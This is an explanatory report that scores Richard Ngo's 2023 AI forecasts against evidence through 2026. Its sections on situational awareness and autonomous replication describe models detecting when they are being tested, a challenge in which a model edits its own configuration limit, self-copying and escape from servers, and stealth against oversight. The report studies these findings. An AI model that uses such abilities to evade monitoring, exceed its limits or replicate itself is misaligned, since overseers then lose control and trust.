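# Richard Ngo's AI forecasts and their track record

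## What did Ngo predict in 2023, and how can the predictions be scored?

Richard Ngo is an AI researcher who writes about AI alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) and the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AGI (an AI system able to do most cognitive tasks about as well as people can). He worked at DeepMind as a research engineer, spent a year on a philosophy PhD at Cambridge and joined OpenAI in 2021. He told the physicist Steve Hsu in an interview that he was OpenAI's futurist. He resigned in November 2024 to do mostly independent research. In his farewell message, which Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* quoted, he wrote that the events of the previous year had made it harder to trust that his work there would benefit the world.

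In spring 2023 Ngo posted two Twitter threads, which he then combined into a short essay, *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). The first half proposes a way to measure progress toward AGI. The second lists ten things he expected neural networks to do by the end of 2025, and four that he expected the best humans to still do better. Forecasts about AGI are seldom checkable. Ngo told Hsu that AGI timelines are ill-defined because nobody knows exactly which milestones to tie the term to, much as nobody in 1500 could have said what would count as the Industrial Revolution. His 2023 list mostly avoids this problem because it consists of specific tasks with a deadline that has now passed.

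### Measuring AI by the time people need

Ngo wanted to stop treating AGI as a binary threshold, so he defined a *t-AGI* as a system that outperforms most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts are given time *t* for each task. The time limit applies only to the experts. He set aside how much computing the AI uses because he thought a system that can do a task at all will almost always be able to do it with a negligible share of the world's computing power. He compared AI with experts because most people have so little experience of most tasks that "beating most humans" at chess or programming means little.

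Ngo's scale starts with a 1-second AGI, which has to beat people at recognising objects in images or judging whether a sentence is grammatical. A 1-minute AGI answers questions about a short passage and looks up facts. A 1-hour AGI sits exams and does most white-collar tasks, such as diagnosing a patient. A 1-day AGI could, for example, review a scientific paper or develop a new app, and a 1-month AGI could found a startup or write a new operating system. A 1-year AGI beats humans at "basically everything". Some projects take people far longer than a year, and Ngo gives Fermat's last theorem as an example, but he thought people can almost always break these projects into pieces that don't require keeping the whole project in mind.

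Ngo added a second number to describe performance beyond any individual's. A *(t,n)-AGI* beats any group of *n* humans working together for time *t*. When he thinks of superintelligence, he typically has in mind a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, a system that outdoes all of humanity working together for a year. One reader objected that eight billion people cannot in practice collaborate on a task for a year. This is true, and it makes the notation more an illustration of scale than a test anyone could run.

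Ngo gave several reasons why longer tasks should be harder for neural networks. The first was that staying coherent over time is very difficult, and that humans still struggle with it even though evolution presumably optimised them hard for it. Language models in particular drift further from the situations in their training data the longer an episode runs. Training on long tasks also takes much more computing and more real-world time, so developers can gather less data. He suspected that current architectures might be bad at long tasks too, but put little weight on this because he expected fixes. The evolutionary argument is the weakest of these. A commenter pointed out that humans acquired abstract thinking only about 50,000 years ago, too recently for evolution to have done much for the kind of coherence that a months-long intellectual project needs. If so, human difficulty with such projects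 is little evidence of how hard it is to engineer a system that can do them.

The researcher Steven Byrnes objected that the type of work matters more than how long it takes a person. Summarising an enormous book takes a month, and AI might be able to do it early. A month of original research on a new kind of lidar (a laser range-finder) involves building concepts that exist nowhere on the internet, and Byrnes thought that language models would never manage it without new algorithms. He added that experts can use such knowledge in a second once they have it. Ngo replied that the fair comparison is with the whole month's research, and that quizzing an AI on one expert's private speciality is a kind of cherry-picking. But he accepted that AI would not become able to do all one-month tasks at the same time. He claimed only that it would reach them closer together than one would expect without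 the framework, which can be tested.

### The list

Ngo said he based the forecasts mostly on intuition, informed by the framework, and used no information specific to OpenAI. He assigned them a probability of more than 50%.

| Subject | Ngo's forecast for the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Situational awareness | Neural networks have it at human level: they understand that they are neural networks, how their actions affect the world, and so on |
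| Planning | They beat any human at writing effective real-world plans with several steps |
| Peer review | They do better than most peer reviewers |
| Apps | They design, code and distribute whole apps on their own, though not the most complex ones |
| Office work | They beat any human on any computer task that takes a typical white-collar worker 10 minutes |
| Fiction | They write short stories that win awards and 50,000-word books fit to publish |
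| Film | They generate coherent five-minute films |
| Autonomous replication | They pass the Alignment Research Center's 2023 tests of whether a model can copy itself and keep itself running, but cannot smuggle themselves out of secure servers or evade cloud providers that try to detect them |
| Relationships | 5% of American adults report multiple romantic or sexual interactions with a chatbot, and 1% a strong emotional attachment to one |
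| Cooperation | Clear examples exist of AIs that share an environment and a complex task, such as writing a 1,000-line function, and cooperate without any multi-agent training |
| Novels | The best humans are still better, though much slower |
| Long plans | The best humans are still better at robustly pursuing a plan over multiple days |
| Science | The best humans are still better at scientific breakthroughs, including novel theorems, though neural networks will have proved at least one |
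| Manual labour | The best humans are still better at typical manual tasks than neural networks controlling robots |

The planning forecast caused the most argument, and Ngo added notes to it. He said that writing down a plan achieves little, because the best plan is often to try something, see what happens and try again. He could therefore expect networks to write better plans than any human while the best humans remained better at carrying plans out. He also said he meant that networks would beat any single human across many domains, not the best human in each. For example, he expected AI to make better business plans than any individual could, averaged over all the businesses that have hired the consultancy McKinsey.

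The film forecast originally specified 20 minutes. Ngo cut it to five and said he had gone back and forth after seeing some recent AI videos. The essay uses five minutes, so that is the version to score.

Several entries combine more than one claim. In the science entry, for example, Ngo would have overestimated networks if they had proved no new theorem by the deadline, and underestimated them if they had overtaken the best mathematicians. The fiction entry requires both prizes and publishable books, and the relationships entry requires two survey figures. If only half of such an entry comes true, scorers should report the halves separately.

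### Turning the list into a score

A commenter asked whether Ngo meant more than 50% for each forecast or for all of them jointly. The first is the natural reading. The second would require a probability of about 93% for each of the ten forecasts if they were independent, and someone that confident would be unlikely to write "more than 50%".

Ngo wrote that his actual predictions were "mostly more like 2 years", but that he had chosen 2.75 years because other people would apply different standards of evaluation. Counting back from the end of 2025 puts the thread in late March 2023, so he himself expected most of the list by around March 2025. Because the extra nine months already allow for stricter judges, it is a weaker defence of a forecast that fails in December 2025 to say that the judge is being too literal. The later date also makes the ten forecasts of AI success easier to meet and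 the four human advantages harder to sustain.

The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. Ngo said only "more than 50%", so nobody can compute his exact score. Each forecast that came true would score between 0 and 0.25, and each one that failed would score between 0.25 and 1. If six of the ten came true, his average could be anywhere from 0.10, which is very good, to 0.55, which is far worse than saying 50% to everything.

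The last step is to count the forecasts that came true and calculate how surprising that count would be. If ten independent forecasts are each held at 60%, six come true on average, and three or fewer come true about 5% of the time, so three hits would look like evidence of overconfidence. The strength of that evidence depends heavily on the assumed credence. With forecasts held at 50%, three or fewer come true about 17% of the time, and with forecasts held at 80%, about 0.1% of the time.

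However, these forecasts are not independent. Most of them depend on how fast general-purpose models improve, so a slowdown would have made many of them wrong at once. If all ten were certain to come true or fail together, a forecaster who correctly gave each a 60% chance would get all ten wrong 40% of the time. The real case is somewhere between that and full independence, so a bad result is weaker evidence against Ngo than the 5% figure suggests, and a good result is also weaker evidence in his favour. The four human advantages help here because slower AI progress makes them more likely to hold. Someone who expects too much of AI will do badly on the ten but well on the four.

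Scoring the forecasts requires knowing what would make them true, and the phrase "beat any human" can be read in two ways. On a strict reading, the AI must beat every living person on every task in the class. On a looser reading, based on the McKinsey example, it is enough that no person has a higher average across a wide range of tasks. For example, if an AI scores 80 out of 100 on each of spreadsheets, scheduling and drafting letters, and an accountant scores 95, 50 and 50, the strict forecast is false because the accountant is better at spreadsheets, but the AI still wins on the loose reading, with an average of 80 to the accountant's 65.

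Ngo gave the averaging explanation only for planning, so applying it to office work is an inference. His framework offers some support for it. He expected the first 100*t*-AGIs to be far better than any human at tasks of length *t*, which for ten-minute tasks means a system at the level of 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. But in 2023 he thought even 1-hour AGI was a couple of years off. His rule therefore does not imply that AI would beat every human at every ten-minute task by the end of 2025, and the loose reading fits better with his other views. Still, he wrote "any human on any computer task", so it is reasonable to read the prediction literally.

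### Verdicts from Manifold

Users of Manifold, a play-money prediction market, turned several of the forecasts into questions. Traders buy YES or NO, the price serves as the crowd's probability, and the question's creator normally decides the answer after the deadline. These questions are useful for scoring because someone other than Ngo wrote down criteria in advance, but those criteria often differ from his.

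The clearest case is Manifold's market *Neural Nets will be able to design, code and distribute whole apps*. Its rules require the AI to write at least 99% of the code, and the app to reach something like 100,000 users, or 1,000 users paying $10 each. Ngo never mentioned users or revenue, so the market could resolve NO even if AI were building and releasing working apps every day.

Two markets cover the office-work forecast. In Manifold's *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks*, which applied the strict reading in full, the creator invited people to propose counterexamples, judged them personally and resolved the question NO on 17 January 2026. One trader noted that the models of 2024 completed about half of a set of tasks lasting 4 to 15 minutes, but that this was an average and the question was about the worst case. The creator also planned to consider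 only publicly available models, and conceded that the answer might be NO even if Ngo was technically right. Another user proposed a small change to a table in his company's software, which had taken him five or ten minutes, and learned that it would count as a counterexample. But he was that quick only because he already knew the code. This is the same issue as Byrnes's lidar problem, and by Ngo's reply to Byrnes, the fair comparison would include the time spent learning the code.

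The other market, Manifold's *Neural Nets will beat any human on computer tasks*, attracted only 26 traders. One of them noticed that the forecast, read strictly, includes impossible cases. For example, if the task is to guess the US president's current location, anyone standing beside the president will beat the network. Others tried to soften the forecast by stressing the word "typical", until a trader on Manifold correctly replied that, as the sentence is worded, "typical" only limits which tasks are eligible, and the network must still beat everyone on each of them.

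For Manifold's *Neural nets will out-perform researchers on peer review by end of 2025*, the creator instead promised to ask Ngo himself in January 2026. AI reviews would be compared with those of the median reviewer at a recent ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Ngo had suggested two tests: have senior conference organisers rate anonymised reviews for helpfulness, or see whether people spot a known flaw in a paper more easily with AI reviews than with human ones. If AI passed one and failed the other, the market would resolve at 50%. If Ngo did not answer, the creator would use a personal estimate, which would be little more than one well-informed person's opinion. Another trader complained that the creator was the second-largest holder of YES, and the creator promised to sell before resolving the market that way if the price was still between 20% and 80%.

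Ngo does not appear to have scored the list as a whole, although a reader of the essay urged him to revisit it. The nearest thing is a remark to Hsu about running a company, which would require an AI to act sensibly for months while clever people try to cheat it. Ngo said that kind of robustness seems "a little harder than we used to think".

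## Did his forecasts about office work, software, science and manual labour come true?

### Ten-minute office tasks

Ngo's forecast about office work failed, largely because models lacked the robustness that he had described to Hsu. The forecaster Peter Wildeford's Manifold market resolved NO. When judging counterexamples, Wildeford treated every user of the site as a typical white-collar worker unless the user had a skill that few others there shared. He counted arranging a meeting among three people by email and finding data on mortality by age in Cambodia. He did not count calling the boss on video while pretending to be in the office, because the AI would have to fake a human identity.

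Counterexamples measure a model's worst performance, which can be far below its benchmark average. Suppose office work consists of 200 kinds of short task, and a model has an independent 99% chance of mastering each. On average it would master 99% of them, but the chance that it masters all 200 is only about 13%. Even mastering all 200 would not satisfy the strict reading, which requires the model to beat everyone at every task.

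On the loose reading, the forecast holds if no person has a higher average than the AI. Averaging usually favours AI because nobody is good at everything, but this forecast covers only things a typical office worker can do in ten minutes. An ordinary worker can do nearly all of them, so the human average is close to the maximum, and a model that often fails at one common kind of task will fall below it.

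Models did often fail at one common kind of task, operating ordinary software by looking at the screen. For *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff member at the research group Epoch AI asked AI agents to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter site Substack. Anthropic's Claude, working in a browser, could not copy the whole text at once and resorted to reading the document screenshot by screenshot. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text but made up the footnotes. Publishing an article on both Substack and Epoch's own website takes a person about two hours, but copying the text and footnotes is a step that would fit into ten minutes. The test was published in February 2026, and agents that failed it are very unlikely to have succeeded in December 2025.

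Epoch AI also cited a finding by the evaluation group METR that time horizons (the length of task that models complete half the time) are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use. A five-hour horizon would then be 3 to 7.5 minutes. Failing half of all five-minute tasks would be unacceptable in an office worker, so the forecast was false on the loose reading too, although it may have been true of tasks that involve only reading and writing text. Epoch estimated that these horizons double about twice a year, which would raise a three-minute horizon to twelve minutes by early 2027, still with failure half the time.

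### Apps

By the end of 2025 AI could write simple apps by itself, but the evidence that it could release them is much weaker. The best overview of that year's coding agents is *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which the forecasting group AI Futures Project checked its own scenario of AI progress, *AI 2027*, against events. The group had predicted that agents would make substantial code changes on their own, sometimes saving hours or days, and judged this fairly accurate. It had also predicted that agents would be impressive in theory but unreliable in practice, and judged this broadly accurate. The best score at the end of the year on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in existing software, was 81%, below the 88% that forecasters in a separate survey had expected.

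Epoch AI also tested whether an agent could build an app. A staff member asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to rebuild the website for an economic model with more than forty parameters. Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its economic predictions were far from the original's, and it lacked features such as a mode for comparing settings. This is weak evidence against Ngo, because he had excluded the most complex apps and the Epoch writer guessed that the job would take a person several days. An agent that can get that far should be able to build a to-do list or a simple game.

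Whether agents can distribute an app without help depends on what counts as help. Putting a web app online can take just a few typed commands, which coding agents handle well, but somebody first has to open a hosting account and pay for it. A phone app also needs a developer account and a store listing, which involve the kind of web forms that the agents couldn't handle on Substack. At one point during that test, Atlas's cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

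On the loose reading, the forecast came true for simple web apps if a person is allowed to supply the accounts, but it failed on the strict reading because no clear case has emerged of an AI taking an app from design to public release by itself before the deadline. The same ambiguity continued in 2026. *Hurtling through 2026*, a forum post from August, mentions visual novels on the games store Steam that are advertised by their makers as almost entirely AI-made, but its author bets that most took more human effort than a one-paragraph prompt.

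### Plans

Nobody appears to have run Ngo's McKinsey comparison between an AI and a single human planner. The nearest substitute is GDPval, a 2025 OpenAI benchmark that compares AI work with that of professionals on realistic tasks from many occupations. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, just before the deadline, and according to Epoch AI it reached parity with the professionals.

Parity on GDPval is consistent with Ngo's prediction that AI would beat any human, because GDPval compares the model with specialists in their own occupations. That is a harder test than the one Ngo had in mind, in which the same person has to write plans for a hospital, a mine and a bank. A model that ties with the specialist in each field will beat any one of them on the average of all three. So if planning is like the rest of GDPval, the loose forecast was true.

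Good benchmark grades may not show that AI can write effective business plans. Epoch's writer points out that benchmark tasks have to be clean and close-ended so that developers can run them quickly and often. Experts grade a finished document, but Ngo predicted *effective* plans, and nobody can fully judge effectiveness until someone carries the plan out. Consultants also learn a lot by asking clients about things that nobody has written down. When the same writer had Claude Opus 4.5 draft a newsletter article, the draft looked acceptable, but even after about forty comments it contained so many small errors that the writer preferred to start again. A business plan with similar hidden errors could get a good grade and still lose the client money.

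The loose forecast was probably true, but the evidence is indirect. The strict one, which required AI to beat the best planner in every field, was false on this evidence, though Ngo had explicitly said he did not mean it. The doubt about practical planning remained in November 2026, when Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, considered it possible that models able to solve the hardest mathematical problems would struggle to plan a wedding.

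### Peer review

Traders on Manifold gave the peer-review forecast a 73% chance in August 2025. Ngo's answer was supposed to settle the market, but he does not appear to have given one publicly. The remaining evidence comes from studies relevant to his two tests, helpfulness and the detection of known flaws.

The traders disagreed about how much the search for flaws should count. One compared it to airport security, where a detector that always reports "no bomb" is almost always right but useless. Most papers have no fatal flaw, so much of the value of reviewing may come from catching the few that do. The creator replied that Ngo's wording compares AI with ordinary reviewers on ordinary papers, which is a low bar. After a quick look at reviews of papers that ICLR rejected in 2024, the creator estimated that more than 10% of the reviews contained no substantial comment on the paper's content.

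There is good evidence that AI peer reviews are helpful. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at AAAI, a large AI conference, between August and November 2025. Each of 22,977 papers received one AI review alongside at least two human ones, and the AI reviews cost less than $1 per paper. The system examined each paper in stages, with separate stages for correctness and significance, and could run code and search the web. It then criticised and revised its own draft. Authors and committee members rated reviews on a scale from −2 to 2, and they rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest difference, 0.67 points, was in identifying technical errors. However, respondents thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues, by 0.38 points, and to contain technical errors, by 0.22.

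Everyone in this trial could see which review came from an AI, and people chose whether to answer the survey. Authors supplied about 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and they may give lower ratings to reviews that criticise their work. The overall averages therefore probably exaggerate the AI's lead. Committee members also preferred the AI reviews, but less strongly.

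In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro the pre-review versions of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. All three models were available before the deadline. Forty-five scientists then judged 2,960 separate criticisms by humans and AI. A criticism counted as fully positive if it was correct, significant and well supported.

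| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Fully positive criticisms |
|---|---|---|
| Best human on each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human on each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The models made more mistakes than the best human reviewer but spent less of their reviews on trivia. The study's design may exaggerate that advantage, because Kim and colleagues limited each AI review to five criticisms, while the average human review had 8.8. They regard the limit as a stricter bar for AI, but it could equally have helped, since a reviewer allowed only five points will leave out the weakest. This is less of a problem for the scientists' judgments of whole reviews. The scientists rated GPT-5.2 as good as or better than the best human on 48.6% of the papers, and as good as or better than the worst on 73.4%. The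 typical reviewer is somewhere between those two, so GPT-5.2 probably matched or beat the typical reviewer more often than not. Reviewers for *Nature* journals are presumably also more careful than the average ICLR reviewer, whom the Manifold market used as its standard.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) contains evidence on the other side, from about 8,000 ICLR papers that had both human and AI reviews. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the higher human score 82% of the time and the higher AI score 71% of the time. But the people who made the decisions had read the reviews, so the human scores partly caused the outcome they are used to predict. Acceptance decisions are also a noisy standard. Kim and colleagues note that when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, each rejected about half of what the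 other accepted.

The evidence on catching errors is weaker. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. But Litvak did not count false alarms, and no human reviewers read the same papers, so we don't know whether most reviewers would have found fewer than 71. The results also date from November 2026, so they are weak evidence about the models of 2025.

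The forecast came true if AI reviews only had to be more useful than most human ones, but it remains unproven if AI also had to be better at finding serious flaws. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) describes work by the computer scientist James Zou, who found that AI is excellent at spotting gaps but that judgment calls still need people.

### Theorems and breakthroughs

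Ngo expected the best humans to remain ahead in science at the end of 2025, but he also expected a neural network to have proved at least one new theorem. It is hard to decide what counts as new. The Manifold market *Neural Nets will generate at least 1 scientific breakthrough or novel theorem* stood at 38% in April 2025, partly because traders could not agree on this. Some pointed to a 2023 paper in *Nature* in which a neural network had found improved sorting algorithms. Others found the improvement unimpressive, and one noted that ordinary automated search had since reproduced it. Someone replied that programmers had been trying to improve these algorithms for years and had missed it. Someone also proposed AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, but a predicted shape is not a theorem.

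A reasonable test of a new result is whether mathematicians wanted it beforehand, because a computer can generate endless true statements that are new only because nobody has bothered to write them down. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose programs and an evolutionary search keeps the best ones, clearly passed that test in 2025. The usual way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square grids of numbers) takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4×4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Anyone can prove the method correct by multiplying out the expressions.

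This half of the forecast came true on either reading. The State of AI Report objects that humans chose the problem, wrote the program that scored the attempts and decided that the result mattered. This would be a good objection to calling AlphaEvolve an independent scientist, but Ngo predicted only a proof, and human mathematicians also work on problems that other people have set.

The other half of the forecast also came true. *Hurtling through 2026* notes that AI models reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, but all failed the hardest problem. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor marked as false a forecast that gave a 60% chance to an OpenAI model solving one of the Millennium Prize problems (famous open questions in mathematics) that year. She also quotes OpenAI's expectation that AI would make "very small discoveries" in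 2026. The bar is even higher outside mathematics. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) suggested that sceptics would find it hard to dismiss an original prediction of an important phenomenon that a laboratory then confirmed. AlphaEvolve's saving of one multiplication is a much smaller achievement than that.

The human lead in mathematics then disappeared within a year. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which Williams calls the first somewhat famous problem resolved by a language model. In *You Should Do a Breakthrough*, Zucker describes how a recent PhD graduate sent GPT-5.6 Pro four short messages and it refuted a graph theory conjecture that had been open for about 30 years. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems, in September and released 706 significant results at once in October.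 On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians verified it with several checkers the next day.

Hardly anyone expected this so soon. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. People still do some of the work. Alpöge worked with Claude, and mathematicians are still checking a rival 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Choosing what to prove is also a different skill from proving it. In a forecast that Taylor collected in 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, used inventing a new Riemann hypothesis as a standard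 for AGI and put it three to five years away.

The order of events fits Ngo's framework poorly. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, he placed novel scientific discoveries at the 1-month AGI level, far above ten-minute office tasks, yet AI had trouble copying footnotes in the same year that it proved the Riemann hypothesis. This supports Byrnes's objection that the type of work matters more than how long it takes a person, but not his choice of example, original research, which he thought language models could never do. A better explanation may be that a computer can check a proof, so a model can make many attempts and discard the failures, but an agent can't discard garbled footnotes it has already published.

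### Manual labour

Ngo's forecast that the best humans would still be better at typical manual work was the safest on his list, and it came true on both readings. He compared people with neural networks controlling robots, so a factory arm that repeats a programmed movement does not count. Even a commenter on *Clarifying and predicting AGI* with much shorter timelines, who expected AI to catch up with everything else on the list of human advantages by the end of 2027, thought manual labour might take another year or two.

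There seems to be no broad comparison of robots with skilled workers such as plumbers, cleaners or builders, so the evidence is mostly that no one has seriously claimed otherwise. In one of the 2026 forecasts that Taylor collected, the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that domestic humanoid robots would be "all demo and very little product". Robotics does not appear to have had a year of progress like the one in mathematics.

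## Did his forecasts about self-knowledge, autonomy, fiction, film and relationships come true?

### Situational awareness

By the end of 2025 models knew a lot about what they were, but they did not use that knowledge reliably. Whether the forecast came true therefore depends on which of Ngo's descriptions of situational awareness one applies. His list describes it as models understanding that they are neural networks and how their actions affect the world. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines it more strictly, as the skill of working out which general knowledge applies to the system itself and its circumstances, and using that knowledge when choosing actions. A model with a lot of this skill would know how its supervisors will react to its behaviour, how they probably trained it, and where other copies might be running.

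Models already had most of the required knowledge about themselves when Ngo made the forecast. Ngo and colleagues report that a March 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85% of a set of hard questions on topics such as its own architecture and training. But they cared mainly about whether systems use such facts robustly without being prompted, which is much harder to test.

"Human-level" is an awkward standard for situational awareness because people and models are in different situations. The broadest comparison is *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models, all available by August 2025, and 36 people on questions about reasoning, self-knowledge, other minds and surroundings.

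| Group | Overall score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Best model | 66.8 |
| Engineers | 66.7 |
| PhD students | 65.8 |
| High-school students | 62.7 |
| Median model | 57.9 |

The best model was about level with the engineers, though a breakdown by model in the same paper gives the best one 64.7, slightly behind the PhD students. However, much of the benchmark has little to do with Ngo's concept. It includes stacking coloured blocks and judging whether a guest's behaviour is polite in a given country. The closest match is a task in which the model reads a text and decides whether it comes from training, testing or real use. This was the only ability on which even the median model beat all three groups of people. But high-school students have no reason to know what a language model's training data looks like, so the models had an advantage over them.

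People did much better on self-awareness, where the weakest human group outscored the median model by about 50%. Part of that gap is assumed, because Li and colleagues gave every human group full marks for recognising their own writing after three people in a pilot study all did so perfectly.

Researchers disagree about whether models can recognise their own writing. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) cites two studies in which models did better than chance and a third, of ten models, in which they rarely did. The third appears to be *Know Thyself?* (2025). According to *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026), 13 of 25 open-weight models internally mark their own messages in a conversation as different from everyone else's, but six of those 13 still can't identify which messages are theirs. Models seem better at describing their own habits. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*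 (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained on examples of insecure code could then state that the code it writes is insecure, without being trained to say so.

Models can also often tell when someone is testing them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. It scored the answers by AUROC, roughly the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, both from 2025, scored 0.76, and Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, scored 0.89. In every commercial family, the newest model did best. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues) found that this ability also rose steadily with model size across 15 open models.

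These models were answering a direct question, so their scores are closer to an upper limit on what they would notice unprompted. There is also some evidence that models notice tests without being asked. *EvalDetectBench* cites Anthropic's finding that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, remarked on being tested rose from 20% to 80% during its training.

A model that notices it is being tested but can't act competently on that knowledge does not seem very aware of its situation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes eleven challenges that require a model to reason about itself as a program running in a particular place. In one, a configuration file limits how much the model can write at a time, and the model has to notice and change the limit to give the longer answer the task needs. Gemini 3 Pro solved three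 of the eleven, even though in some transcripts it reasoned correctly that it was a language model in an artificial environment.

The forecast came true on a loose reading, which relies on Ngo's short explanation, but failed on a strict one, which uses his full definition and a human standard. Newer models' scores at recognizing when they are being tested suggest that the gap to the human standard narrowed in 2026.

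### Autonomous replication

Ngo expected models to pass the tests that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had run on GPT-4, but not to escape from secure servers or hide from cloud providers. The published results support the second prediction better than the first.

ARC tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could gather resources and copy themselves without human help. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), from the same group after it became METR, call this "autonomous replication and adaptation", where adaptation means coping with unfamiliar obstacles. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was ineffective at it. ARC had not given the early versions additional training for the tasks, and OpenAI noted that the final model had improvements, such as a longer memory for text, that might have helped.

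A year later the result was hardly better. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports a 0% success rate over 100 trials on similar tasks, although GPT-4o completed some of the individual steps. A score like this can hide progress. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each right 60% of the time, it finishes the whole task about 0.6% of the time. At 95% per step, it finishes 60% of the time. A score of zero in August 2024 is therefore compatible with a pass sixteen months later, and coding agents improved a great deal in those months.

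But none of these results amounts to a pass. The tests had no official pass mark, so people who count completed steps could judge the results differently from people who require a complete, unaided run. The first half of the forecast remains unproven by either standard, though it is more plausible by the looser one.

The second half of the forecast, where Ngo was cautious about escape, looks correct. Avoiding a cloud provider's attention requires stealth, and Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro solved only one of four challenges that involved pursuing a goal without arousing suspicion. It concluded that the model lacked the skills to get around even basic oversight. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* lists a leading model copying out its own weights and running elsewhere as something that has not happened yet, and gives it a 16% chance by March. This half was also easier to get right,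 because a single system with good security is enough to stop a model that can manage everything else.

### Cooperation

AI agents were working together by the end of 2025, but it is less clear that their cooperation was emergent, by which Ngo meant that nobody had trained them to do it.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *Into the mist* in February 2026 that most demonstrations of agents collaborating had so far involved tens or perhaps hundreds of them. Groups of that size are more than large enough for Ngo's forecast, because his own example was a group of AIs writing a 1,000-line function. Commercial coding tools such as Claude Code could already split a job among several agents and combine the results.

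People designed this division of labour. A main agent gives a sub-agent a job, the sub-agent reports back, and neither has to work out for itself that cooperating would be useful. That doesn't count against Ngo's forecast, because he ruled out only multi-agent *training* and didn't predict that agents would invent teamwork. Human colleagues also cooperate when a manager has told them who does what.

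The training condition is harder to check, because developers disclose little about how they train their models, and a company that sells multi-agent tools has a reason to train its models to work together. The forecast probably came true on the loose reading, since general-purpose models could coordinate when someone put them in a shared workspace, but it is unproven on the strict reading, because outsiders can't rule out that the models were trained to do this.

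The most famous example, a social network for AI agents called Moltbook, became popular at the end of January 2026, after the forecast's deadline. Clark describes posts about whether agents should relate to Claude as a god and about what the site's ten most popular posts had in common. He regards Moltbook as the first case of tens of thousands of agents interacting in the messy real world. Even without the deadline, it would fit the forecast poorly, because the agents mostly talked and had no common task. The closest they came to cooperating was when some posted about security holes in the software that many of them ran on.

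Clark also asks what would happen if someone turned Moltbook into an environment for training future models. That would make this forecast impossible to test, because any later cooperation could result from the training.

### Short stories, books and novels

Nobody has settled whether an AI had written a prize-winning story by the deadline. In May 2026 the Commonwealth Foundation announced the five regional winners of its annual short story prize, which had attracted more than 7,800 entries. Readers soon suspected that AI had written some of the winning stories. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, classified two of the five as AI-written and another as substantially AI-written.

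The previous year's prize matters more for Ngo's forecast because those winners came before the deadline. According to The Argument's *The literary world is sleepwalking into an AI disaster*, Pangram also judged one 2025 winner to be substantially AI-written. A New Statesman essay by the person whose X post started the dispute puts the number at two.

The writers deny using AI. The Foundation said that everyone on the shortlist had personally confirmed using no AI, and that it had verified this after further consultation with them. The New Statesman essay objects that it is unclear how anyone could verify this. The Foundation does not screen entries and said it must rely on trust until there is a reliable detector that can also handle unpublished fiction. It did ask Claude about one story, and Claude replied that the story was almost certainly AI-written, but a chatbot's opinion is much weaker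 evidence than a result from a detector with a measured error rate.

The Argument reports that economists at the University of Chicago tested several detectors in 2025 and found that Pangram wrongly flags at most one human text in 200. At that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm among five human-written winners is about 2.5%, and the chance of three or more is about one in 800,000. The 2026 results are therefore very hard to explain as bad luck. A single flag in 2025 is less conclusive, though two would happen by chance in only about one year in 4,000.

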